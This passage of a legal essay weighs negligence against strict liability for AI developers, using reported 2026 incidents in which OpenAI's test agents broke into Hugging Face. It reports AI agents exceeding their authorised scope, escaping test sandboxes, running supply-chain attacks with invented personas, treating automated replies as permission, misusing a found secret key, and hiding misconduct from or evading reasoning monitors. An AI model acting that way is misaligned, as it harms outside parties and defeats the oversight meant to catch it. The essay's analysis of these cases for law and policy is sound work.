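A plaintiff in negligence must show what reasonable care requires in training, evaluating and containing a frontier model, and then prove that the developer fell short of it. Weil regards this as the central difficulty. Courts usually look partly to industry custom, but only a handful of companies train such models and their methods keep changing. Even developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals they intended.

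Hugging Face could challenge how OpenAI trained, tested and contained its models. It could argue that OpenAI should not have trained a model to be persistent and to work in teams without finding out what else it would then do, though an expert would need the training records to support that. It could also argue that OpenAI should not have tested the models with their safeguards off. Weil considers this Hugging Face's best argument but doubts that it would succeed, because a developer learns something valuable from testing a less constrained model. Finally, it could argue that a careful company would not have let every test agent reach a shared package server, and would have stopped the run after the June alert. The August reports make this last argument much stronger than it looked in July. With any of these arguments, Hugging Face would also have to show that the missing precaution would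 have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence on these points, including training records, agents' transcripts, alert logs and staff messages. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the intruder had done on its servers but could not tell who the intruder belonged to. A plaintiff can demand a defendant's documents in discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over relevant material, but must then pay experts to interpret them. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, METR's three researchers needed AI agents to get through the transcripts.

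This breach was also unusually easy to litigate. As Weil notes, OpenAI had identified itself and published its decision to weaken the safeguards, and it could afford to pay. Victims of the next intrusion may never learn who attacked them, or even that they were attacked. Strict liability would not help them, because they would still have to prove whose model caused the damage.

Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who defends negligence as the main rule for AI, calls this the "proof-of-breach problem" and thinks it is real but limited. When a model behaves egregiously, he thinks the plaintiff will probably find enough evidence in discovery to reach a jury. But the cost and uncertainty of litigation reduce what a victim can expect from a settlement and may deter some from suing at all. As early support, he cites a Florida federal court's refusal to dismiss a suit against Character Technologies,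 a chatbot company. The ruling is thin support because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, without requiring evidence.

Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach the jury by showing that the model had clearly malfunctioned. Courts already allow a similar inference when an accident itself suggests that someone was careless. Under his rule, Hugging Face would need little more than proof of the break-in to reach a jury, although OpenAI could still argue that it had been careful. His rule would therefore remove much of the evidentiary case for strict liability.

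In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) raises another objection to negligence, that courts ask only narrow questions about care. Better evidence would not fix this. If an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether he should have been driving a lighter car. Weil expects judges to treat developers the same way, asking whether they used established safety techniques but not whether they should have built such a model at all.

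Weil is predicting what judges will do, but the doctrine itself gives them more latitude. According to the Second Restatement's commentary, which Henson quotes, when an activity's value does not justify its risk, "it may be negligence merely to carry it on". Still, Weil is probably right about what usually happens, because a plaintiff who can name a missing precaution has a much easier argument than one who asks a jury to condemn a whole line of research.

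Strict liability would also be simpler to apply once it was in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that courts would not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. Porcaro likewise wants to spare judges and juries from deciphering new research. But a judge applying either Restatement would still have to consider what reasonable care can achieve before designating the activity as abnormally dangerous. Later cases would be simpler if other judges followed that ruling.

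### Why an employer's liability does not reach an agent

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, Hugging Face would not need to prove that OpenAI had been careless. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and instructed them well.

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, it commits no legal wrong for which the company could be held liable. Weil explains that a model is neither a legal person with duties under tort law nor an employee. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, covers those who "intentionally" access a computer without authorization, and Weil reads that language as written for humans. Hugging Face would therefore have to show that someone at OpenAI was careless, whereas OpenAI would have been liable for the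 same break-in by an employee even if no one there had been careless.

Courts or legislatures could fill the gap by treating models as if they had tort duties. Weil illustrates this approach with a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a top score on the test OpenAI had given them, so their conduct resembles the first case. A model that pursued a goal its developers never intended would be closer to the second, and its developer would probably escape liability. That is an odd result, since such a model is more alarming than one that cheats at its assigned task. Strict liability for dangerous activities would not depend on this distinction.

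The gap also affects agents that work for customers. Weil imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks, so even a careful user could not prevent or detect the fraud. The victims have no claim against the user, and they may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

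Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make the developer liable in that case. The victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Because some torts depend on a state of mind, the bill would let a court presume that the model had the intention the court would infer if a person had done the same thing. The developer could rebut that presumption.

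This is strict liability without any finding of abnormal danger. It depends on what the model did, not on how risky the work was, so it would cover a fraud by a modest business assistant. It would not cover an accident for which a human in the model's place would have been blameless, whereas a blaster is liable even for those. Ramakrishnan cites a smaller step, a 2025 California statute that stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense but leaves the plaintiff to prove the rest of the claim.

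### Who should bear the loss

Easier proof would not help the victims of a developer who was careful. For these victims, supporters of strict liability argue from fairness. The Second Restatement's commentary, as Henson quotes it, places responsibility on anyone who "for his own purposes" creates an abnormal risk of harm to his neighbors, and says that such an enterprise must "pay its way". The commentary accepts that an activity may be useful enough to justify continuing it, but not "at the expense of the innocent person" whom it harms.

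OpenAI ran the July tests for its own purposes, and Hugging Face, which had no say in them, had to clean up afterward. OpenAI could reply that measuring dangerous abilities benefits the public, since somebody has to find out what these models can do. That is a good reason to allow the tests, but on the commentary's reasoning it does not justify making Hugging Face pay for the clean-up. Chief Judge Fuld gave much the same answer about the tunnel in Brooklyn.

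Bystanders are also less able than customers to protect themselves. Weil points out that dissatisfied customers can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, while bystanders have no such leverage over a developer.

*Just Strict Liability* warns that officials who treat the doctrine purely as a policy tool can in effect subsidize the activities they favor by classifying them as ordinarily dangerous, which places them under the lenient negligence rule. Weil prefers open subsidies, such as grants, tax credits or prizes, if AI development benefits the public more than developers can earn from it. Accident victims then don't have to cover part of the cost.

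The fairness argument alone does not determine which activities should carry strict liability. Every driver imposes some risk on other people for his own purposes, yet courts apply negligence to most road accidents. Supporters therefore still have to show that the risk from AI is "abnormal", meaning unusual in size or kind.

### Spyware as a comparison

In *Spyware Blasts*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Novo (2025) applied the doctrine to commercial spyware, which gives its operator secret access to a phone or computer. She asked whether journalists whose devices a government had infected could sue the spyware's maker in California, where courts use the same six factors as section 520. She knew of no earlier case on this theory.

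She found three similarities between making spyware and blasting. The spyware maker acts for its own profit and knows the danger. The danger persists despite precautions, since companies that cancelled contracts with abusive governments did so only after the abuse. The victims contribute nothing to the harm, because some spyware infects a phone without the owner clicking on anything.

Novo's argument is weaker on who is responsible. Governments operate the spyware, and American courts have held that someone who possesses a dangerous instrument is not automatically liable when another person takes it and commits a crime with it. Novo answers that a spyware maker may stay closely involved, choosing the method of attack for each target and providing technical support. She considers a claim in California possible but difficult and advises against trying the theory in the UK.

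An AI developer could cite a 2023 case that Novo reports, in which a New York court applied the six factors to a laboratory's research on viruses in China and refused to call it abnormally dangerous. The virus was very dangerous, but the researchers could reduce the risk by taking reasonable care. A model that can hack, kept in a sandbox, is much like a virus in a laboratory. A plaintiff could respond by citing rocket motor testing, which Novo lists among the activities in California's cases on the doctrine. There too, a company tests something powerful for its own benefit, and strangers may suffer if the test goes wrong.

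Novo's argument applies only partly to a general-purpose model. Spyware that enters a journalist's phone is doing what its maker designed it to do. People use frontier models mainly for other work, and developers forbid such intrusions and can probably make them much rarer, as OpenAI's experiments after the breach suggested. An AI developer can therefore argue more strongly than a spyware maker that its activity is valuable and that care can reduce the risk. But it has a weaker argument against being held responsible, at least for the 2026 intrusions, because OpenAI itself, not a government or other customer, was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A model trained and sold mainly for breaking into computers would be much closer to spyware.

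### Tigers and dynamite

The wild-animal comparison fits the July breach in ways that the blasting comparison does not. A tiger acts on its own, and its keeper can train and cage it but cannot fully control it. If it escapes and injures someone, the victim does not have to prove what was wrong with the cage. OpenAI's agents likewise chose their own target and escaped through previously unknown flaws.

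But the rules on animals are separate from section 520, and a court could not simply apply them to software. They also classify animals by species, so the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable even if that tiger has always been gentle. AI models are harder to classify because the same model can fix a customer's spreadsheet and, an hour later, break into a server during a test. Courts have also been reluctant to extend strict liability to familiar and useful animals, and one refused to do so when Jay Rhodes sued over his friend's ram. OpenAI could argue that a publicly available model such as GPT-5.6 Sol is more like these animals than like a tiger, because it is also familiar and useful.

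The law treats blasting as an abnormally dangerous activity. The Third Restatement's commentary, which Novo quotes, singles it out because it causes harm "essentially on its own", without any meaningful contribution from the victim or anyone else. An AI intrusion usually needs a weakness in someone else's system, such as the way Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. Taking care may also reduce the risk more for a developer than for a blaster. A blaster who has laid the mats and measured the charge can do little else, whereas a developer can add classifiers, closer monitoring and tighter isolation. Crop dusting, which Weil also mentions, may be a better comparison than blasting, because the pilot aims at one field and some of the spray drifts onto the next.

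Weil's explanation of why AI differs from guns makes his comparison with dynamite harder to sustain. He writes that nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, while AI developers are building safeguards to prevent misuse. If those safeguards work well, the danger is less inherent in AI than in dynamite. Weil answers that current techniques are imperfect and may not work on more powerful systems. A plaintiff would have to support that engineering claim with evidence.

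## The case for negligence, and for less liability still

Ramakrishnan agrees with supporters of strict liability that frontier models can be dangerous, that victims may struggle to prove carelessness, and that existing law would leave some victims without compensation. He would still keep negligence as the main rule and change parts of it, because he thinks strict liability would deprive the public of useful things that a general-purpose model can do.

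### Benefits that the developer is not paid for

A developer collects only part of the value its model creates. A customer may pay for a subscription, but the customer's employer, patients or readers also receive external benefits, for which they pay the developer nothing. A strictly liable developer would still pay for all the harm, so it could drop features that do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan considers this a problem with strict liability in general, but a worse one for frontier models, whose range of uses he compares to that of computers and the internet.

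In his main example, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack, then breaks into a crypto wallet and steals its contents. If developers were strictly liable for every misuse of their models, this developer would have to pay for the theft because its model taught programming well. He expects virtually all courts to reject that result.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the lessons earn the developer $10 million a year and are worth another $40 million to students and the companies that hire them. They also lead to $15 million a year in thefts that reasonable care cannot prevent. The lessons do $35 million more good than harm, but a strictly liable developer would lose $5 million a year on them and would withdraw them. Under negligence, the lessons would continue, and the victims of the thefts would get nothing from the developer. If the lessons were worth only $2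 million to students and employers, they would do more harm than good, yet a developer liable only for carelessness might have no reason to stop.

Most of these decisions are about how a model answers particular questions. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who asks which doses of a common medicine are safe and which are not. Developers can steer the answer through training examples and written principles. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it would have reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the information was unjustified. Strict liability could also push developers away from consumer chatbots, whose users include many people with mental health problems, and toward business customers.

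The same reasoning applies to hacking, because a model that finds weaknesses for attackers can also find them for defenders. Ramakrishnan thinks that once many such models exist, releasing another might help defenders more than attackers, and the developer would get no credit for that under strict liability. But he admits that nobody yet knows how AI will change the balance between attack and defense.

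The programming lessons are a good argument against strict liability for all misuse, but the main supporters of strict liability propose a narrower rule. Ramakrishnan also considers a rule limited to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities. He objects that courts could not easily separate those capabilities from ordinary ones, and that they have seldom applied the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to sellers.

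His argument about benefits is also weaker for the 2026 intrusions, which all happened during developers' own tests. Making OpenAI pay for a break-in during a test would not give it a reason to stop a chatbot from teaching programming. It would make testing more expensive, and testing has external benefits too. But a developer could reduce its exposure by isolating its tests better, without depriving the public of anything.

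### Subsidies instead of a weaker rule

Supporters of strict liability usually answer the argument about external benefits by proposing subsidies alongside strict liability. Shavell argued for this combination in 2018, and Weil takes the same view of AI. In the example of the programming lessons, a public grant of a little over $5 million a year would keep the lessons available, and the developer would still compensate the victims.

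Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could work out the right amount. He thinks this would be difficult even for cars, and harder for models whose uses nobody can list in advance. He also argues that a general subsidy would not affect the decisions that matter. A developer that received $1 billion for AI research would still save $5 million a year by dropping the lessons. However large its grant, a strictly liable developer would also have a reason to refuse a request for code with both innocent and malicious uses, even if the user was probably innocent.

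Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would solve this problem. Ramakrishnan thinks such a scheme would take great expertise to run and no legislature is likely to enact one soon. Until one does, he thinks courts should not impose strict liability on activities with large external benefits. He is also not persuaded that a business should leave the market if it can't pay for the harm it causes, because liability has probably driven out some valuable vaccines.

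He is convincing about everyday features, where a government would have to subsidize millions of separate answers. Hacking tests are much easier to identify. A government could pay a developer to run specific tests, on condition that they are securely isolated. A targeted subsidy therefore looks feasible for the kind of testing that led to the 2026 intrusions, although a judge cannot order a legislature to fund one.

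### When going ahead is itself careless

Weil has complained that negligence covers only missing precautions. In a July 2026 manuscript, he extended this complaint to harm from behavior that nobody can yet predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

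Society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, so few judges would let a jury find a driver careless for taking a longer route to enjoy the scenery. Ramakrishnan sees no similar acceptance of dangerous AI systems. He found no case in which a developer argued that its model's behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, a defense he thinks would invite punitive damages. The developers instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions.

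The cases support him on what the law allows. But a drug too harmful for anyone to take is an extreme example, whereas a frontier model has many good uses.

### A wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan accepts that existing negligence law has a serious gap. The general duty of care covers bodily injury and property damage, but a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress exists only in limited situations. In his example, a famous stock trader carelessly lets his parrot escape, and the parrot says things that sound like clever market predictions. A listener who acts on them and loses money has no claim against the trader. Under current rules, someone defrauded by an AI sales agent would likewise have no claim against its developer, even a careless one.

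To fill the gap, he would have courts recognize a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. The agent would not need legal duties of its own, and the developer would still be liable only for its own carelessness. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing financial loss as far too broad. He thinks even a duty to avoid enabling fraud would go too far, because a programming teacher could be sued whenever a student became a fraudster.

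He offers several grounds for the new duty. Developers have promised governments to guard against such behavior, and he thinks it plausible that courts should now stop them from denying that responsibility. Courts have also created new torts before, including those protecting privacy, when the law fell behind common moral views. And a developer has a closer connection to an agent's misconduct than a teacher has to a student's, because it made the agent.

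The nearest precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let a plaintiff sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded outsiders, although the loss was purely financial. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known about the risk because of the employee's past behavior. Hugging Face could point to a similar history, since OpenAI's agents had reached the internet in May and taken over an internal server in June.

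### Malfunction as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan's second reform, which deals with proof, would create a malfunction doctrine within negligence. It builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from some accidents. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction, but product rules apply only when someone sells or distributes the product, so they would not cover a model that a developer runs only for itself.

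He suggests several definitions of a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model's behavior would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, whether it violated a clear expectation of safety, or whether it went against the developer's specific intentions. In the milder version of his rule, a plaintiff who proves a malfunction reaches the jury without expert testimony or any other evidence of carelessness, and the jury may decide either way. In the stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves it took reasonable care.

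The rule would help plaintiffs who cannot find an independent expert. Ramakrishnan points out that most of the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies, and that outside testers depend on those companies for access to models. His example is METR, some of whose staff used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This matters for Hugging Face because METR's report is among the best outside evidence about the July breach.

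One advantage of negligence suits is that they can reveal how developers work, and plaintiffs who need less evidence may uncover less. Ramakrishnan accepts some of this loss because he thinks it is arguably wrong to make a deserving plaintiff bear extra costs for everyone else's benefit. Plaintiffs would also still have a reason to investigate, since proof of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages. In a suit over the suicide of teenager Adam Raine, for example, his family alleges that OpenAI rushed out a chatbot over the objections of its safety staff.

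The doctrine is weak where the technology is least reliable, because a malfunction is good evidence of carelessness only if careful developers can usually avoid it. If Weil is right that nobody can make powerful models behave reliably, even a careful developer's models will malfunction, and a jury will learn little from a malfunction about whether the developer was careful. The plaintiff would then have to argue that running the model at all was careless.

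### Hugging Face's claim under each rule

Negligence law already covers some escapes from a test environment. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of researchers who ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages property on millions of machines. The developer in that example could be liable for failing to contain the worm. A negligence claim by Hugging Face would be harder to make. It has reported copied data and an expensive clean-up but no physical damage, so OpenAI could argue that it owed no duty to prevent that kind of loss.

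Ramakrishnan discusses a very close case, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's online database without destroying data or causing tangible harm, and the company spends a lot of money working out what happened and protecting itself. Hugging Face's clean-up costs are the same kind of loss. He reads existing tort law as giving the company in his example no remedy. A court that wanted to help would have to borrow from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to define a new duty for the developer. It would also have to apply that duty to agents the developer uses internally, since Ramakrishnan usually writes of "releasing" agents and OpenAI never released most of the ones involved.

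With that duty in place, Hugging Face would probably reach a jury under the malfunction doctrine. A person who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime, and the agents also disobeyed instructions to use only the specified weakness. OpenAI could respond with evidence about its sandbox and the unknown flaws in JFrog's software. Hugging Face would still want to show the jury the June alert and the advice to let the run continue. Under the stronger version of the rule, Hugging Face would win if the jury found the evidence of care evenly balanced.

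Hugging Face would then have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused the break-in. Weil considers this requirement a serious obstacle, but Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax it when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the carelessness caused it. Hugging Face could argue that sharing one package server among the test agents made an escape more likely, and that an escape followed. Under strict liability, it would need to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused the damage, and OpenAI has said the agents were its own.

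| | Ordinary negligence | Negligence with both reforms | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover a clean-up without physical damage? | Doubtful | Yes, if the court adopts the new duty | Doubtful under either Restatement |
| What must Hugging Face show about OpenAI's care? | That OpenAI failed to take a reasonable precaution | Only the malfunction, to reach a jury | Nothing |
| What if the jury finds that OpenAI was careful? | OpenAI wins | OpenAI wins | Hugging Face can still win |
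| What new law does the claim need? | Perhaps none, if the loss counts as property damage | A new duty and a new rule of evidence | A ruling that the activity is abnormally dangerous |

On the known facts, Hugging Face might do better under the reformed negligence rule than under strict liability, which courts designed for harm to people and property. It would give up assured recovery against a careful developer, but the June alert makes it doubtful that OpenAI was careful. If a careful developer's agents destroyed physical equipment, the victim would do better under strict liability. The victim would have a strong claim if a court had designated the activity abnormally dangerous, but would lose in negligence if the jury believed the developer's evidence of care.

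Ramakrishnan calls his reforms modest extensions of existing law. That description fits the malfunction doctrine, which resembles rules that courts already use. The new duty is a larger change, because a judge would have to base a claim against a careless company on a prohibition on human hackers. Ramakrishnan treats the details, and whether courts should ultimately recognize such duties, as difficult questions.

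### A dispute among people worried about advanced AI

Some opponents of strict liability share Weil's fear of catastrophe. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, they argue that it is unfair to make a developer pay regardless of the steps it took, because nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. They would rather have lawmakers turn good safety practices into legal duties and require developers to prove they met them. This is close to the stronger version of the malfunction doctrine, except that it would not require first showing a malfunction.

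The argument that strict liability is unfair to careful developers is incomplete, because if the developer does not pay for the harm, a victim who was at least as careful does. Critics of strict liability therefore need a reason to favor the developer, and they offer the wider benefits of AI. They also point out that courts have set standards of care in other technical fields, which is a fair reply to the claim that frontier AI is too complicated for judges and juries.

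The critics' other main objection is that AI does not resemble the activities that already carry strict liability. Blasting had visibly hurt people and everyone agreed it was dangerous, whereas AI had caused no catastrophe and experts disagreed about the risk. The 2026 intrusions have weakened this objection for hacking, but they do not settle the disagreement about catastrophe, which was the critics' main subject.

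The critics also claimed that Weil accepted that advanced AI was very unlikely to meet the legal definition of an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil replied that they had misrepresented him. He thinks that training and deploying frontier models is clearly uncommon, and that the evidence supports finding a highly significant risk even with reasonable care. He still believes that courts should classify these activities as abnormally dangerous, and had conceded only that they were unlikely to do so by applying existing doctrine mechanically.

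### Less liability than negligence

Others think that even negligence exposes developers to too much liability. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, compares AI to electricity. A power company sells current for almost any purpose and does not normally have to pay when a customer uses it to commit fraud. The comparison fits the programming lessons, where a customer decides to misuse something of general value. It does not fit the July breach because OpenAI was running the agents itself, and a power company can expect a lawsuit if it carelessly lets its own line fall on a neighbor's house.

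Ball prefers private governance. In one form, a private body sets safety standards, and developers that meet them are protected from lawsuits. The standards could be more precise than a jury's idea of reasonable care, and experts could update them faster than courts decide cases. But bystanders would lose their claims in exchange for standards they had no part in setting. Contracts do not solve this problem either. A developer and its customers can agree on who pays for accidents between them, but they cannot sign away the rights of a company their agent attacks.

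He is not opposed to all regulation. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2025 paper he wrote with Ball, in which they suggest that the minimum might be to require developers to disclose important facts about their riskiest activities.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, is concerned that liability could set norms before people have settled what responsible AI development looks like. Weil also starts from the lack of settled standards but concludes that courts should stop asking whether the developer was careful. The argument for waiting is stronger for new questions, such as how much testing a model needs before release, than for computer break-ins, which the law has prohibited for decades. Courts are also more likely to act too late than too early. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take years or even decades, and that most claims settle before a court makes any new law.

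In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan suggested that detailed rules for AI might be premature and that tort law was the better way to govern it. By 2026 he had concluded that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that no form of tort liability would be enough. He now wants laws that require developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their work, and that empower government officials or independent experts to check that they do so before anyone is harmed.

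## How much risk remains after reasonable care

Supporters of negligence and supporters of strict liability disagree partly about how often a careful developer's models would still break into other people's computers. That frequency matters under both Restatements because factor (c) of section 520 and the first condition of section 20 both concern the risk that remains after reasonable care.

The size of that residual risk depends on whether a model can break into a well-run network, how readily it does so without being asked, and how reliably safeguards stop it. Researchers have measured the first of these most thoroughly, mostly on models with their safeguards switched off.

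### What the models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' offensive cyber ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must take over step by step. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. But the network was small and weakly defended. AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alerts.

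AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* recounts. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both solved it before the year ended. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July breach, never solved it.

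Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research divisions, security software on its machines, and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research division. They formed theories about how the defenses worked, tested those theories and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

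The models had some help. AISI had switched off their safeguards and a Windows password protection, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services from the start. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defense agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, but he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

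OpenAI had already reached a similar judgment about GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 it classed the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also reported that in one test on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws.

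Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a set of challenges on real software and hardware, the model failed to solve most of the medium and hard ones and solved none of the "elite" ones.

A plaintiff could use the Critical designation to show that OpenAI foresaw the danger. The designation is less helpful on residual risk, because it describes what the model could do without safeguards. The framework requires safeguards at that level even for internal use, and OpenAI released the model because it believed its safeguards were good enough.

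### What the models do unasked

AISI has also tested what models do when nobody tells them to attack outsiders. It gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models generated the responses to its commands, so no real system was in danger. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

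*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, with its classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented people to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, but it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment as approval.

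The rate depended heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's system card reports a rate of 60 in 499 runs, or 12 percent, when AISI's instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 in 500, or 0.4 percent. The gap between 12 and 29 percent is a reason not to treat either number as a fixed property of the model. GPT-6 Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, and AISI does not yet know how much that affected its behavior.

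OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The tests differed, so both results can be right, but a judge could not conclude from them that newer models are generally safer or less safe. In July, AISI had found that every model it tested sometimes took forbidden or out-of-scope actions in its cyber tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6 percent.

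Hacking tests invite this behavior, and most people use models for other work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, using the same software and instructions as in normal use but simulated tools. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases, about one in 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model found a service's secret key and used it to read workplace messages. None of the cases OpenAI describes is a break-in at another company. But at that rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, and some would involve the same disregard for permission that made the July breach possible.

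### What is known about safeguards that are switched on

After the July breach, OpenAI tightened controls on its own use of GPT-6 Astra. It now encrypts saved copies of the model and uses software to monitor every use. The model had to pass tests of whether it stays within its instructions before employees could use it widely. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet these rules. For outside customers, it has added similar monitoring to its classifiers.

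There is some reason to think such measures work. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior in its three incidents, and OpenAI's early experiments after the breach suggested that its production safeguards could make attacks outside the task more than 100 times rarer. However, Anthropic's statement is a prediction, and both companies were assessing their own products. AISI ran its range and supply-chain tests with safeguards off, so they cannot confirm either claim.

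OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra reveals less of its misconduct there than earlier models did. The model also sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to evade the monitors. OpenAI expects that if later models continue the trend, it will soon have much less confidence that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehavior. A developer could then take the same care as before and leave a larger residual risk.

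### Incident rates over many runs

AISI had its own incident in July 2026, while testing seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 10 runs out of 122, or about 8 percent, in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, or 0.004 percent of those it reviewed. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times higher.

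| | AISI's July tests | Anthropic's review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | 122 | 141,006 |
| Runs with an incident | 10 | 6 |
| Rate per run | 8.2% | 0.004% |
| What counts as an incident | Any unsanctioned action against outsiders on the live internet, even if it failed | Unauthorized access to an organization's real systems |
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake in the six runs |
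| Runs needed for an even chance of one incident | About 8 | About 16,300 |

These rates measure different things. AISI counted failed attempts, and its investigation found no resulting harm, so its count under Anthropic's stricter definition might be close to zero. AISI also used one demanding kind of task, while Anthropic searched a large archive in which many runs probably never gave a model that was stuck on its task access to an open connection. The rates also depend on the model. AISI counted 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 percent), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs by the other five models.

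Even a very low rate can produce incidents if a developer runs enough tests. If each run has the same independent chance p of an incident, the chance of at least one in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At AISI's rate, 50 runs give a 98.6 percent chance of at least one incident. At Anthropic's rate, reaching the same chance takes about 100,000 runs, fewer than Anthropic's review covered.

In practice the runs were not independent. One of AISI's agents left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same challenge. When incidents cluster like this, quiet periods last longer than the formula predicts, and the outbreaks that follow are worse.

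The published counts are also minimums. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which happened in January but went unnoticed until August. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents by late October. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that most happened in May or June but that OpenAI identified or published them months later. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, writes that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though these may not all have been break-ins.

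A court would want to know the rate of break-ins after reasonable care, the number of runs and the likely damage. Suppose a developer does a million test runs a year. At the rate in Anthropic's review, about 43 would end in a break-in. If safeguards made break-ins 100 times rarer, there would still be about two every five years. That risk would be tolerable if each break-in were like the intrusion by Anthropic's research model, which compromised a single application, but highly significant if one of them was likely to shut down a hospital.

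### Whether the 2026 incidents were avoidable

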